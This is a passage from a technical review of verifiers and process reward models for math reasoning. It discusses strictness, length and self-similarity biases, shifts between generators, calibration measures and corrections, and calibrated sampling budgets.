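| FARE-20B | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
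| FARE-20B, majority of eight checks | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 |

With a single check, the fine-tuned FARE-20B appears better at finding errors and much stricter. The percentages are consistent with a test of 158 wrong and 42 correct solutions, so FARE-20B located 15 more errors and passed six fewer correct solutions. A difference of six solutions is weak evidence that strictness changed. Voting restored most of the lost pass rate without losing any of the located errors, which suggests that many of the extra false rejections were inconsistent from one check to the next. Zhou and colleagues did not report results for gpt-oss-20B with eight votes, so the size of the remaining difference is uncertain.

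The comparison also favors FARE-20B, which had the prompt used in its training, while gpt-oss-20B ran at a low reasoning setting and used about a third less computation per solution. FARE-20B may locate more errors partly because its checks are longer.

The filtering step should, if anything, have made FARE-20B more lenient, because it removes more flawed solutions than correct ones. If a model locates a particular error in one check out of five, all four checks miss it 41% of the time, and the filter drops the example. The filter drops almost no correct solutions if the model passes them nine times out of ten. At these rates, an even mix of correct and flawed solutions would become about 63% correct, a log-odds shift of roughly 0.5 towards passing. The single-check results moved in the opposite direction, so something else in the training data or the prompt must have outweighed this effect.

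A shift in strictness on one benchmark may not carry over to another generator's solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites a verifier that works without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. These differences are larger than the effect of PRISM or FARE's training, so a developer who tunes a verifier for strictness needs to test it on solutions from the generator it will check.

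## Features other than correctness that move a step's score

A verifier can give equally correct steps different scores because of their length, style or subject, or the model that wrote them. Comparing average scores doesn't reveal this bias, because long steps, for example, may be wrong more often than short ones. A cleaner test changes one feature of a step while keeping its meaning and correctness fixed, and measures how much the score changes.

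In the pens and notebooks example, step 3 gives 12 + 30 as 43. A tester could rewrite it as "Next, we add the cost of the pens to the cost of the notebooks, which gives a combined total of 12 + 30 = 43 dollars." The sum is still wrong, so the score should stay near 0.06. If it rises to 0.30, the extra words have made the verifier more lenient. (The experiment on earlier check-and-repair exchanges worked this way, changing only the context, and the same design would suit anchoring on a reference answer.)

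The tester should do the same with correct steps, because whether a new cutoff can repair the bias depends on how the scores of both correct and wrong steps change. Suppose a verifier gives plain correct steps 0.73 and plain wrong steps 0.27, and padding adds 3 to the log-odds of any step. Padded correct steps then score 0.98 and padded wrong steps 0.88. If every step is padded, a cutoff of 0.95 separates correct from wrong. If only some are padded, no single cutoff works, because a padded wrong step scores higher than a plain correct one, and the developer needs separate cutoffs for padded and plain steps. If padding also raised wrong steps to 0.98, separate cutoffs would fail too, because padded correct and padded wrong steps would have the same score.

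### Length

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested how a step's length affects its score from scalar verifiers for mathematics. They lengthened steps by repeating them or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 write wordier versions with the same meaning. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

Part of that rise may be legitimate, because a wordier version can spell out a justification that the original left implicit, which is a reason to raise an uncertain score. Repeating a step adds no such information, so it is the cleaner of the two tests. A rewrite of the same length would show how much of the change comes from DeepSeek's style.

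The correction in *CoLD* tries to subtract the part of the score that length alone would produce. A second network, the bias estimator, reads the step with random noise added, which is meant to hide the meaning and leave surface features such as wordiness. If r is the verifier's score, b the estimator's output and σ the sigmoid function, the corrected score is

r × σ(b) − c × σ(b) − α × length

where c and α are constants. The last term is a flat penalty on length. The developer can train the estimator for an existing verifier or train the two together. Joint training penalises any correlation between r and length, rewards a correlation between b and length, and uses cross-entropy to keep r × σ(b) close to the correctness labels.

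Penalising the correlation between step length and score goes further than the counterfactual definition requires. Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so even a perfect judge of correctness would give them lower scores on average and incur the penalty.

The corrected score is also no longer a probability. The first two terms equal (r − c) × σ(b). Since r is below 1, every corrected score is negative when c is 1.1, the value that worked well across generators. The scores can still rank solutions, but a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all of them.

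The main experiment used best-of-16 selection, with a verifier trained on PRM800K and solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Correction | MATH500: right answers | MATH500: average length | GSM-Plus: right answers | GSM-Plus: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Length penalty | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Bias estimator | 44.8% | 525 | 71.5% | 304 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
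| Estimator, joint training | 48.2% | 495 | 73.2% | 237 |
| Estimator, penalty, joint training | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

The full method picked the right answer on 22 more of MATH500's 500 problems, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. The gains were smaller with two weaker generators, averaging 1.1 points each across both benchmarks. Applying the estimator and penalty to the Qwen team's existing verifier, without retraining it, raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 45.0% to 49.0%.

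Half of the 16 candidates were lengthened versions of the other half. Choosing an original over its lengthened copy shortens the selected solution without changing the answer, so some of the drop in length comes from how the test was built. Joint training without the penalty achieved 3.4 of the 4.4 extra points on MATH500 while cutting length by only 11%, so the accuracy gain isn't all due to shorter selections. Joint training may have improved the verifier in other ways.

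When a comparison of long and short steps doesn't hold the content fixed, the effect of another feature can look like an effect of length. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with the human labels on 594,690 steps from PRM800K. GPT-5-mini passed 83.1% of the steps, while people had marked 91.3% as sound. The gap was wider for computation steps, at 14.8 points, and for verification steps, at 14.5. GPT-5-mini was also stricter on steps late in a solution. If computation steps tend to be longer than others, GPT-5-mini would appear to penalise length even if length itself had no effect.

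*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that extra length can raise or lower scores from reward models that judge whole answers. Its test compares a correct answer to a mathematics question (171 words on average), a wordier version of that answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). An older model based on DeBERTa rewarded the extra words, while newer models can overcorrect and penalise them. The incorrect answer allows the effect of length to be compared with the effect of correctness. A small preference for wordiness does little harm if incorrect answers still score far below both correct versions.

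Any set of solutions mixes long and short steps, so length bias affects their scores unevenly. A single cutoff can't correct this, but separate cutoffs for short and long steps might. *CoLD*'s flat penalty is a simple version of that idea, and on its own it barely changed accuracy.

### The verifier's own solutions and those of related models

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check one another's solutions. The benchmarks covered mathematics, logic, puzzles, general knowledge and science. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning and then judged each solution as a whole, so the results don't directly show how verifiers score individual steps.

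Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions written by themselves or by other models in their family, but slightly fewer written by models from other families. In a separate analysis of 12 models, Lu and colleagues measured how similar each pair's solutions were. False acceptance rose with similarity both within and across families, so a verifier from another company isn't necessarily a safe choice if its own solutions resemble those of the model it checks.

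They repeated the analysis using the log-likelihood that the verifier assigned to the solver's text, after subtracting each solver's average. When this log-likelihood was 0.1 per token higher, the false acceptance rate was about 2.4 points higher within families and 4.6 points higher across families.

This pattern could come from shared blind spots rather than favouritism, since a model that makes a certain mistake when solving a problem may well make it again when checking. The effect can look even stronger if the model also checks its work while solving. Suppose a model always catches half of its errors and always misses the rest. If it never checks while solving, it will later pass half of its wrong solutions. If it does check and repairs what it catches, only the errors it misses remain, so it will pass all of its remaining wrong solutions, even though its ability to check hasn't changed.

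Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from verifying their own solutions afterwards. Training the Qwen models to reason made them accept their own wrong solutions more often and reject their correct ones less often. Leniency alone could cause both changes, so the averages don't show how much worse the models became at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

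A test for favouritism would have a verifier score the same wrong solutions twice, once in their original words and once reworded in another model's style. If the pass rate stayed the same, the solutions would be passing because the verifier misses their errors, not because of their style. No score cutoff would catch errors that the verifier misses every time, so the remedy would be a verifier that misses different errors.

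### Stronger generators

The 68% and 17% rejection rates mentioned earlier come from *Variation in Verification* (2025), in which Zhou, Xu and colleagues paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators on mathematics, knowledge and language reasoning. Both rates are for the verifier Qwen2.5-72B, with Llama-3.1-8B as the weaker generator and Qwen3-32B as the stronger one.

A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, which could explain such a gap. The team therefore compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per generator for each problem. Nearly all the verifiers still caught fewer errors as the generators got stronger. Their pass rates on correct solutions rose only slightly, but most were already high.

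The case studies in *Variation in Verification* suggest that strong generators' mistakes are harder to spot because strong generators carry an early mistake through consistently, while weak ones contradict themselves. In the worked example, step 3 gives the wrong total, 43, and step 4 subtracts that same number. A weaker generator might write 43 and then subtract 45, and a verifier could spot that mismatch without redoing the addition.

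The rejection rates alone aren't enough to tell whether a stricter cutoff would solve the problem. Qwen2.5-72B rejects 68% of the weak generator's wrong solutions, so if it passes 90% of the correct ones, d′ is 1.75. If it passes 97% of the strong generator's correct solutions, d′ falls to 0.93, and much of the drop in rejection rate comes from worse discrimination. If it passes 99.7%, d′ is unchanged and the whole drop comes from leniency. Because both pass rates are close to 100%, which explanation fits depends on only a few solutions.

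Comparing pairs of solutions separates a judge's leniency towards a generator from its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong solution from the same generator. Extra leniency towards that generator would raise both solutions' scores equally and leave the choice unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from poorer discrimination.

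In one study, researchers used three methods to train each of three models as judges on solutions to olympiad-style problems. The weaker solution generators solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on the weaker generators' solutions were less accurate on the stronger generators' solutions. Retraining on the stronger generators' solutions improved accuracy on those solutions in every case, by up to 7.6 points.

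Judges usually did best on the kind of solution they had trained on. Eight of the nine judges retrained on stronger generators' solutions did worse on weaker generators' solutions, so the stronger generators' mistakes are not simply harder for every judge. Updating the training data still did little harm to performance on the weaker generators' solutions, where the retrained judges did about as well as the judges trained on those solutions.

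The shift between generators is therefore uneven, at least for fine-tuned judges. A developer who changes the generator should set a new cutoff, but recovering some of the lost accuracy will require new training data or a better verifier. In their work on verifier strictness, Zhou and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to prefer methods that need no retraining, since specialised verifiers can quickly go out of date.

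### Familiar patterns and the move from mathematics to code

The wording of a step can also cause a false rejection. Zhou and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's mistakes on ProcessBench and found that the model sometimes treated matters of style as errors in reasoning. In one case, it rejected a correct description of a rectangle measuring 4 yards by 5 yards on the grounds that it wasn't clear which side was the length.

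Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that verifiers prefer solutions with similar underlying patterns, even across subjects. They trained one scalar verifier on mathematics and another on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B, and had each select solutions in its own subject. To compare two solutions, they estimated how much each weight in a reference model contributed to processing each text, then measured how closely the contributions matched.

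| Mathematics solutions | Code solutions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Not selected by a verifier | Not selected by a verifier | 26.75 |
| Selected by a verifier | Not selected by a verifier | 29.07 |
| Not selected by a verifier | Selected by a verifier | 29.42 |
| Selected by a verifier | Selected by a verifier | 30.95 |

The solutions that the two verifiers selected were the most alike. But selection in mathematics alone raised similarity by 2.32, and selection in code alone raised it by 2.67. If the two effects added up, similarity with both selections would be 31.74, above the observed 30.95. The verifiers may therefore just be picking more typical solutions, or more correct ones, which happen to resemble each other.

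The comparison also doesn't measure how close the selected solutions are to the training data. The results from Singh and colleagues are better evidence that familiarity matters, although they concern accuracy rather than bias toward certain patterns. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a solution that includes rethinking gets a higher score. A direct test would be to add "wait, let me double-check" to correct and wrong steps, without adding a check, and compare the scores.

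Their test of transfer from mathematics to code is more informative. Each verifier chose among eight programs for problems from four coding benchmarks. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Generator | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics verifier | Code verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
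| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics verifier did better in eight of the 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. Its ability to rank solutions clearly carried over to code, as ThinkPRM's did. The two datasets also differed in label quality, so the result doesn't show that mathematics is generally better training for judging code. The mathematics data drew on PRM800K and was filtered to keep only examples where several models identified the same error, while a language model labelled the code data. The base model also already had substantial knowledge of programming.

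Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so these results don't show whether a cutoff tuned on mathematics would work on code. The earlier comparison with medicine gives little reason to assume it would. A developer who wants pass-or-fail verdicts on code needs some labelled code steps to set the cutoff.

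## Measuring and correcting calibration

Before measuring calibration, a developer has to decide whether the score should predict that a step is correct or that a particular generator will reach the correct answer from it. A verifier that judges every step correctly can still look overconfident when its scores are compared with a generator's success rate. If it assigns a score of 1 to each of 100 error-free partial solutions and a weak generator completes 60 of them correctly, its scores overestimate that generator's success rate by 0.40 on average.

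The right calibration target depends on how the scores will be used. Checking whether an argument is sound requires scores that match step correctness, while deciding whether to let a generator continue, or how many more solutions to sample, requires that generator's probability of success.

### Measures of calibration error

Let q be a score and y the observed result. For step correctness, y is 1 or 0. For success probability, y is the share of rollouts that reached the right answer. Four measures are common, and lower is better for all of them:

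- The **Brier score** is the average of (q − y)².
- The **positive Brier score** is the average of max(0, q − y)², so it counts only overestimates.
- **Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average score and the average result, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of scores in it.
- **Average calibration error** uses the same gaps but gives every occupied bin equal weight.

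Suppose a verifier scores ten partial solutions, and the generator finishes each of them once.

| Score | Number of solutions | Finished correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 (0%) | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.27. The average calibration error is higher, at (0.15 + 0.75 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.40, because it gives the single solution scored 0.75 as much weight as the five scored 0.95. The Brier score is 0.26 and its positive version is 0.24, so overestimates account for nearly all of the squared error.

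Five of the ten solutions succeeded, so a verifier that gave every solution a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. All its scores would fall into one bin, where the average score equals the average result. Park and colleagues warn that measures based on bins can give good results to verifiers whose scores collapse in this way. The Brier score is better at exposing the problem. Replacing the original scores with the observed rates of 80%, 0% and 25% also gives an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.155, compared with 0.25 for the constant verifier. An ECE is therefore of little use without a Brier score or a measure of ranking.

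Rollouts also add noise. If the true success probability is p, the share of successes among k rollouts varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/k. Even a verifier that output the exact probability would have a Brier score of up to 0.031 when measured against eight rollouts. The noise affects ECE less because it mostly averages out within bins that contain many steps.

### How optimistic the scores are

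Park and colleagues measured how well existing verifiers predict success probability. The six generators were two Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models, and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each generator wrote eight solutions per problem, then eight rollouts from every partial solution. The problems came from MATH500 and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a much harder American competition with 60 problems across the two years.

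The expected calibration error of the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter verifier ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME, depending on the generator. Almost all the errors were overestimates. In the worst case, on AIME with the R1-trained Qwen model as the generator, overestimates made up 97% of the Brier score.

Some of this overestimation comes from the difference between the two targets, since the Qwen team's labels are meant to mark correct steps. That difference can't explain all of it, because the Math-Shepherd verifier learned from rollouts and its scores were also too high. Its hard labels count a step as positive if any of eight rollouts succeeds, which would inflate the scores even for the generator that supplied the rollouts. Neither verifier's input identifies the generator that will continue the solution.

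On AIME, the verifier's largest calibration errors were on solutions from the two R1-trained generators, although the Qwen-based one solved more problems than any other generator. The verifier probably detected more of the weak generators' mistakes and gave those solutions low scores, while the stronger generators' mistakes looked plausible enough to score highly.

### Corrections that relabel the scores

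The simplest corrections leave the verifier alone and translate its scores, using a set of solutions with known results.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. Scaling keeps the scores in the same order, but it can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a verifier that gives 0.9 to solutions that succeed 30% of the time. On AIME, where the best of the six generators solves 14% of problems per sample, scores that start above 0.5 would remain at least 0.36 too high on average. Platt scaling can move scores across 0.5 because it multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.

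**Isotonic regression** fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose equal numbers of solutions score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with success rates of 20%, 50%, 30% and 60%. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and maps both 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.40. The new scores can tie but never reverse the original order.

**Histogram binning** replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. If solutions scored between 0.9 and 1 succeed 55% of the time, every such score becomes 0.55. Nothing keeps the bins in order, so a higher raw score can end up with a lower corrected one. (Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, take a similar approach to a judge that grades the subgoals of tool-using models from 0 to 3, adjusting its grades with statistics on how accurate the subgoals turned out to be.)

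All of these methods give solutions with the same raw score the same corrected score. Suppose a verifier gives 0.9 both to solutions to school problems that succeed 95% of the time and to solutions to olympiad problems that succeed 15% of the time. If the calibration data contains equally many of each, both get a corrected score of 0.55. The ECE on that mix is zero even though every score is wrong by 0.40, and on a test with only olympiad problems the ECE is 0.40.

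Park and colleagues fitted the three methods on MATH problems. The simple corrections often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose success the verifier overestimates almost everywhere, but they typically failed on AIME.

A correction fitted on little labelled data can be enough to calibrate a verifier's estimates of step correctness. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested the Qwen team's verifier on the 16,548 labelled steps of ProcessBench. After a correction fitted on 100 labelled solutions, its ECE was 0.012. Park and colleagues found far larger errors for the same verifier, but they tested its uncorrected scores as estimates of success probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor's conditions were also easier, since the fitting and test solutions came from random halves of the same benchmark.

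A comparison with two other models in the same test shows why the ECE alone isn't enough. One, a judge built by the researchers' own company, FuturixAI, outputs a probability without writing an explanation. The other uses the probabilities that a language model of the same family assigns to the answer options.

| Verifier, corrected with 100 labelled solutions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
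| Language model, option probabilities | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |

The three ECEs are nearly equal, but the Brier scores differ because some models separate correct steps from wrong ones better than others. Before correction, the language model's ECE was 0.211 and its AUROC was already 0.940, so the correction fixed its calibration without changing how it ranked the steps.

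### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues' own method retrains part of the verifier, so the correction can depend on the problem and the reasoning as well as the raw score. The retrained verifier outputs several quantiles of the success probability instead of a single number. The true probability should fall below the 10% quantile only one time in ten, which makes that quantile a cautious estimate.

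For a prediction r, an observed success rate p and a quantile level β, the loss is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, overestimating by 0.2 adds 0.18 to the loss, while underestimating by 0.2 adds only 0.02. Raising r slightly increases the loss at rate 1 − β for each solution whose p is below r and decreases it at rate β for each solution whose p is above r. These effects balance when a share β of the solutions have p below r, so the loss is lowest when r is the β quantile of p.

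The team trained the verifier on 500 problems from the MATH training set to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. To reduce the compute needed for training, they added small trainable matrices to every fourth layer and replaced the output layer, initialising the new one so that every quantile started at the verifier's original score. Generating the rollouts takes the most compute. With eight solutions per problem, 20 steps per solution and eight rollouts from each step, a developer needs about 640,000 rollouts for the 500 problems, and has to repeat the work for each generator.

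The table shows the ECE of the Qwen team's verifier before and after this correction, with the 50% quantile as the corrected score. The last two columns give the average calibration error remaining on AIME and the share of AIME problems that the generator solves with one sample.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME, after, equal bin weights | AIME problems solved |
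|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.399 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 0.289 | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.283 | 8.9% |
| R1-trained Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.157 | 7.8% |
| R1-trained Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.126 | 14.1% |

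The ECE fell for every generator on both sets of problems, and the largest drop was from 0.5078 to 0.0689. The gains on AIME are impressive because the correction was trained on MATH problems. But the lowest AIME figures partly reflect how rarely the generators succeed. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a verifier that always predicted 0 would have an ECE of about 0.004, the same as the corrected verifier.

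When all bins are weighted equally, the errors on AIME remain large. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap is still 0.40, five times the ECE. The corrected verifier must therefore be accurate on the many solutions that are very unlikely to succeed, but far off in some of the bins that contain few solutions. Those bins may hold the few solutions worth acting on.

On MATH500, average calibration error rose for two generators, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for the R1-trained Qwen model. These increases are uncertain because the published uncorrected values of the two measures agree to four decimal places for all six generators on MATH500. This is unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error.

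Using the 50% quantile also hurts the corrected verifier's calibration. Suppose it gives the same score to ten solutions, six with a success probability of 0.1 and four with 0.9. The median is 0.1, but the average is 0.42, so predicting the median gives an ECE of 0.32. Training it to predict the average would avoid this error.

In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the same four corrections on problems that combine images and text. They fitted each correction on a fifth of their verifier's dataset and tested it on four other benchmarks.

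| Correction | Brier score | Positive Brier score | ECE | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.244 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.280 | 0.255 |
| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.261 | 0.297 | 0.271 |
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.173 |

Quantile regression was clearly better on all four measures. An uncorrected verifier trained on the full dataset had an ECE of 0.257, so the simple corrections may not have helped. Histogram binning should have an ECE near zero on new problems from the mix it was fitted on, so almost all of its ECE of 0.297 probably comes from testing it on different benchmarks.

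Quantile regression treats each quantile separately, so its estimate of the 50% quantile can fall below its estimate of the 10% quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. *Distributional Process Reward Models* avoids this with optimal transport, a method for mapping one probability distribution onto another. The learned mapping never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross. Users can also request any quantile without retraining.

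On AIME, this method cut the Qwen verifier's ECE by 52% on average across the six generators, compared with 25% for quantile regression. For five of the generators, the remaining error was still between 0.30 and 0.42. The comparison doesn't show that optimal transport beats Park and colleagues' method, because the later paper's version of quantile regression trained only a new output layer. Figures from the two papers also can't safely be compared with each other, because the uncorrected errors differ even though both papers used the same verifier and the later team used Park and colleagues' data. For the R1-trained Qwen model on AIME, the later paper reports an uncorrected error of 0.77, while Park and colleagues report 0.51.

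### Deciding how many solutions to sample

Park and colleagues wanted calibrated scores mainly to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem. If each solution is right with probability p, independently of the others, then n solutions are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a chance C of at least one right solution, the generator needs

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

samples, rounded up. With C = 0.99, a score of 0.9 calls for 2 samples. If the true probability is 0.3, those two contain a right solution only 51% of the time, and the generator needs 13.

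Uncertainty about p also affects how many samples are needed, even when the average estimate is right. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Putting the average of 0.5 into the formula gives 7 samples, but if p is 0.1, all seven will be wrong 48% of the time. Keeping the overall chance of failure below 1% requires 38 samples. *Distributional Process Reward Models* chooses the number of samples by averaging the chance of success over the whole predicted distribution. Park and colleagues instead put the 10% quantile of p into the formula, which also raises the number of samples for uncertain problems.

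In the main test, the verifier scored the problem before the generator wrote anything, and the formula set the number of samples, up to 64. The original verifier then picked a solution, because recalibrating for the budget doesn't require changing the ranking.

With uncorrected scores from the Qwen team's verifier, the formula gave an average of 1.04 samples per problem on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. The formula gives one sample only if the score is at least 0.99, so almost every problem must have scored that high. These scores make sense for a verifier trained to detect wrong steps, since a solution with no steps contains no wrong ones. But they are useless as estimates of success, and accuracy was about the same as with a single sample.

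The table compares always drawing 64 samples with the adaptive budget from corrected scores. "Used" is the average number of samples per problem.

| Generator | MATH500: 1 sample | MATH500: 64 samples | MATH500: adaptive | Used | AIME: 64 samples | AIME: adaptive | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 41 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 23 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 62 |
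| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 16 | 15.0% | 15.2% | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15 | 11.7% | 18.9% | 58 |
| R1-trained Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 22 | 18.3% | 12.2% | 62 |
| R1-trained Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 20 | 26.7% | 18.0% | 62 |

On MATH500, the adaptive budget reduced the number of samples by 36% to 77% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. It used about four times as many samples on the hardest problems as on the easiest. Accuracy stayed well below the 99% target, partly because the target only covers the chance that at least one sample is correct, and the verifier still has to pick it. The limit of 64 samples is also too low to reach the target when p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is below about 0.07.

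On AIME, most problems hit that limit, so the method saved few samples, but accuracy still fell by 8.7 points for the R1-trained Qwen model and by 6.2 points for the R1-trained Llama. The smaller budget is unlikely to be the main cause, since the Qwen model's total saving equals the full budget for about two problems, while its accuracy loss equals five problems. Llama-3.2-1B used all 64 samples on every problem and still got a different result. The fixed-budget figures appear to come from one set of choices on 60 problems, while the adaptive figures average 100 trials, so chance could explain much of both the losses and the gains.

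Correcting the scores helped less when the verifier's original scores were less optimistic. With uncorrected Math-Shepherd scores, Qwen2.5-7B used 5.5 samples per MATH500 problem and reached 84.4% accuracy. With corrected scores, it used 6.7 samples and its accuracy fell to 83.5%. Correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, but the model used 41 samples per problem.

A good budget also can't make up for a verifier that ranks solutions badly. When ReasonEval-7B chose among 64 solutions from the R1-trained Qwen model, it picked a right answer for 62.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 75.6% for a single sample. Yet its uncorrected scores were among the better calibrated.

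In beam search, the corrected scores determined how many continuations to generate for each partial solution. On MATH500, this adaptive search used between 37% and 99% of the fixed budget. It lost at most 1.2 points, and the R1-trained Llama gained 15 points with 40% of the budget. This gain is puzzling, because generating less shouldn't help so much unless the full search was harmful. Each setting had only one run, and to save time the team applied the search only at every fifth step.

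### A lower bound with a guarantee

Training for the 10% quantile doesn't ensure that 10% of new cases will fall below it. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee by measuring the errors on data that played no part in training. Park and colleagues use a one-sided version in their theoretical analysis:

1. Train the quantile predictor on one part of the labelled data.
2. On the other part, subtract the observed success rate from each prediction. Positive differences are overestimates.
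3. Sort the differences and find the one at the required level. With 99 held-out cases and an allowed failure rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest.
4. Subtract that number from every new prediction.

If the 90th smallest difference is 0.15, a prediction of 0.60 becomes a lower bound of 0.45. For new cases drawn the same way as the held-out ones, the observed success rate meets or exceeds the bound at least 90% of the time.

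Combining this with the sampling formula gives a chance of at least C × (1 − β̃) that one of the samples is right, where β̃ is the allowed failure rate. With C = 0.99 and β̃ = 0.1, this minimum is about 89%. The theorem requires an unlimited number of samples. For the final answer to be right as well, the verifier must always pick a right solution when there is one, and the MATH500 results show that it doesn't.

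The guarantee holds only on average over cases, so the bound can fail more often on hard problems as long as it fails less often on easy ones. It also requires new cases to resemble the held-out ones. A bound fitted on MATH problems therefore has no guarantee on AIME, and a bound fitted on one generator's solutions has no guarantee on another's. Because partial solutions to the same problem resemble each other, a developer should hold out whole problems rather than individual steps.

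### A different generator or harder problems

Qiao and colleagues split the error in a predicted success probability into two parts. Let r be the score, q₁ the success probability of the generator whose rollouts trained the verifier, and q₂ that of the generator in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

If the verifier outputs 0.80, and the success probability is 0.75 under the old generator and 0.45 under the new one, the total error is 0.35. Of that, 0.05 is the verifier's error on the old generator, and 0.30 comes from the change of generator. Better training on the old rollouts can't remove the 0.30.

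Their method, BayesianPRM, is designed to reduce both parts. It attaches 20 scoring heads to one model and trains a small network to give more weight to the heads that best predict held-out rollouts for similar solutions. It then shifts weight towards the heads that give lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is its score. The shift is so strong that if two heads have equal weight and score 0.6 and 0.4, the second ends up with 98% of the weight, and the combined score is 0.404.

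On the four image-and-text benchmarks, BayesianPRM had an average ECE of 0.186, compared with 0.257 for an ordinary verifier. The method from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, which predicts a distribution for each success probability, did worse than both, at 0.286. BayesianPRM shifts scores down, which helps when the generator succeeds less often than the verifier predicts but could make the scores too low for a stronger generator.

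New rollouts seem to improve calibration more than making scores more cautious in general. In the experiment above, the held-out labels came from older models than the generator being tested. When Qiao and colleagues relabelled the held-out data with rollouts from that generator, BayesianPRM's ECE fell from 0.186 to 0.126.

Changing the generator is less of a problem when the target is correctness, because a finished solution's answer is right or wrong no matter which model wrote it. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this with scores for complete solutions. They fitted Platt scaling for FuturixAI's judge on 1,024 solutions that four models wrote for MATH problems, then kept the scaling fixed while a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the judge's scores. Over 25,600 solutions, the ECE was 0.074, and the average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training.

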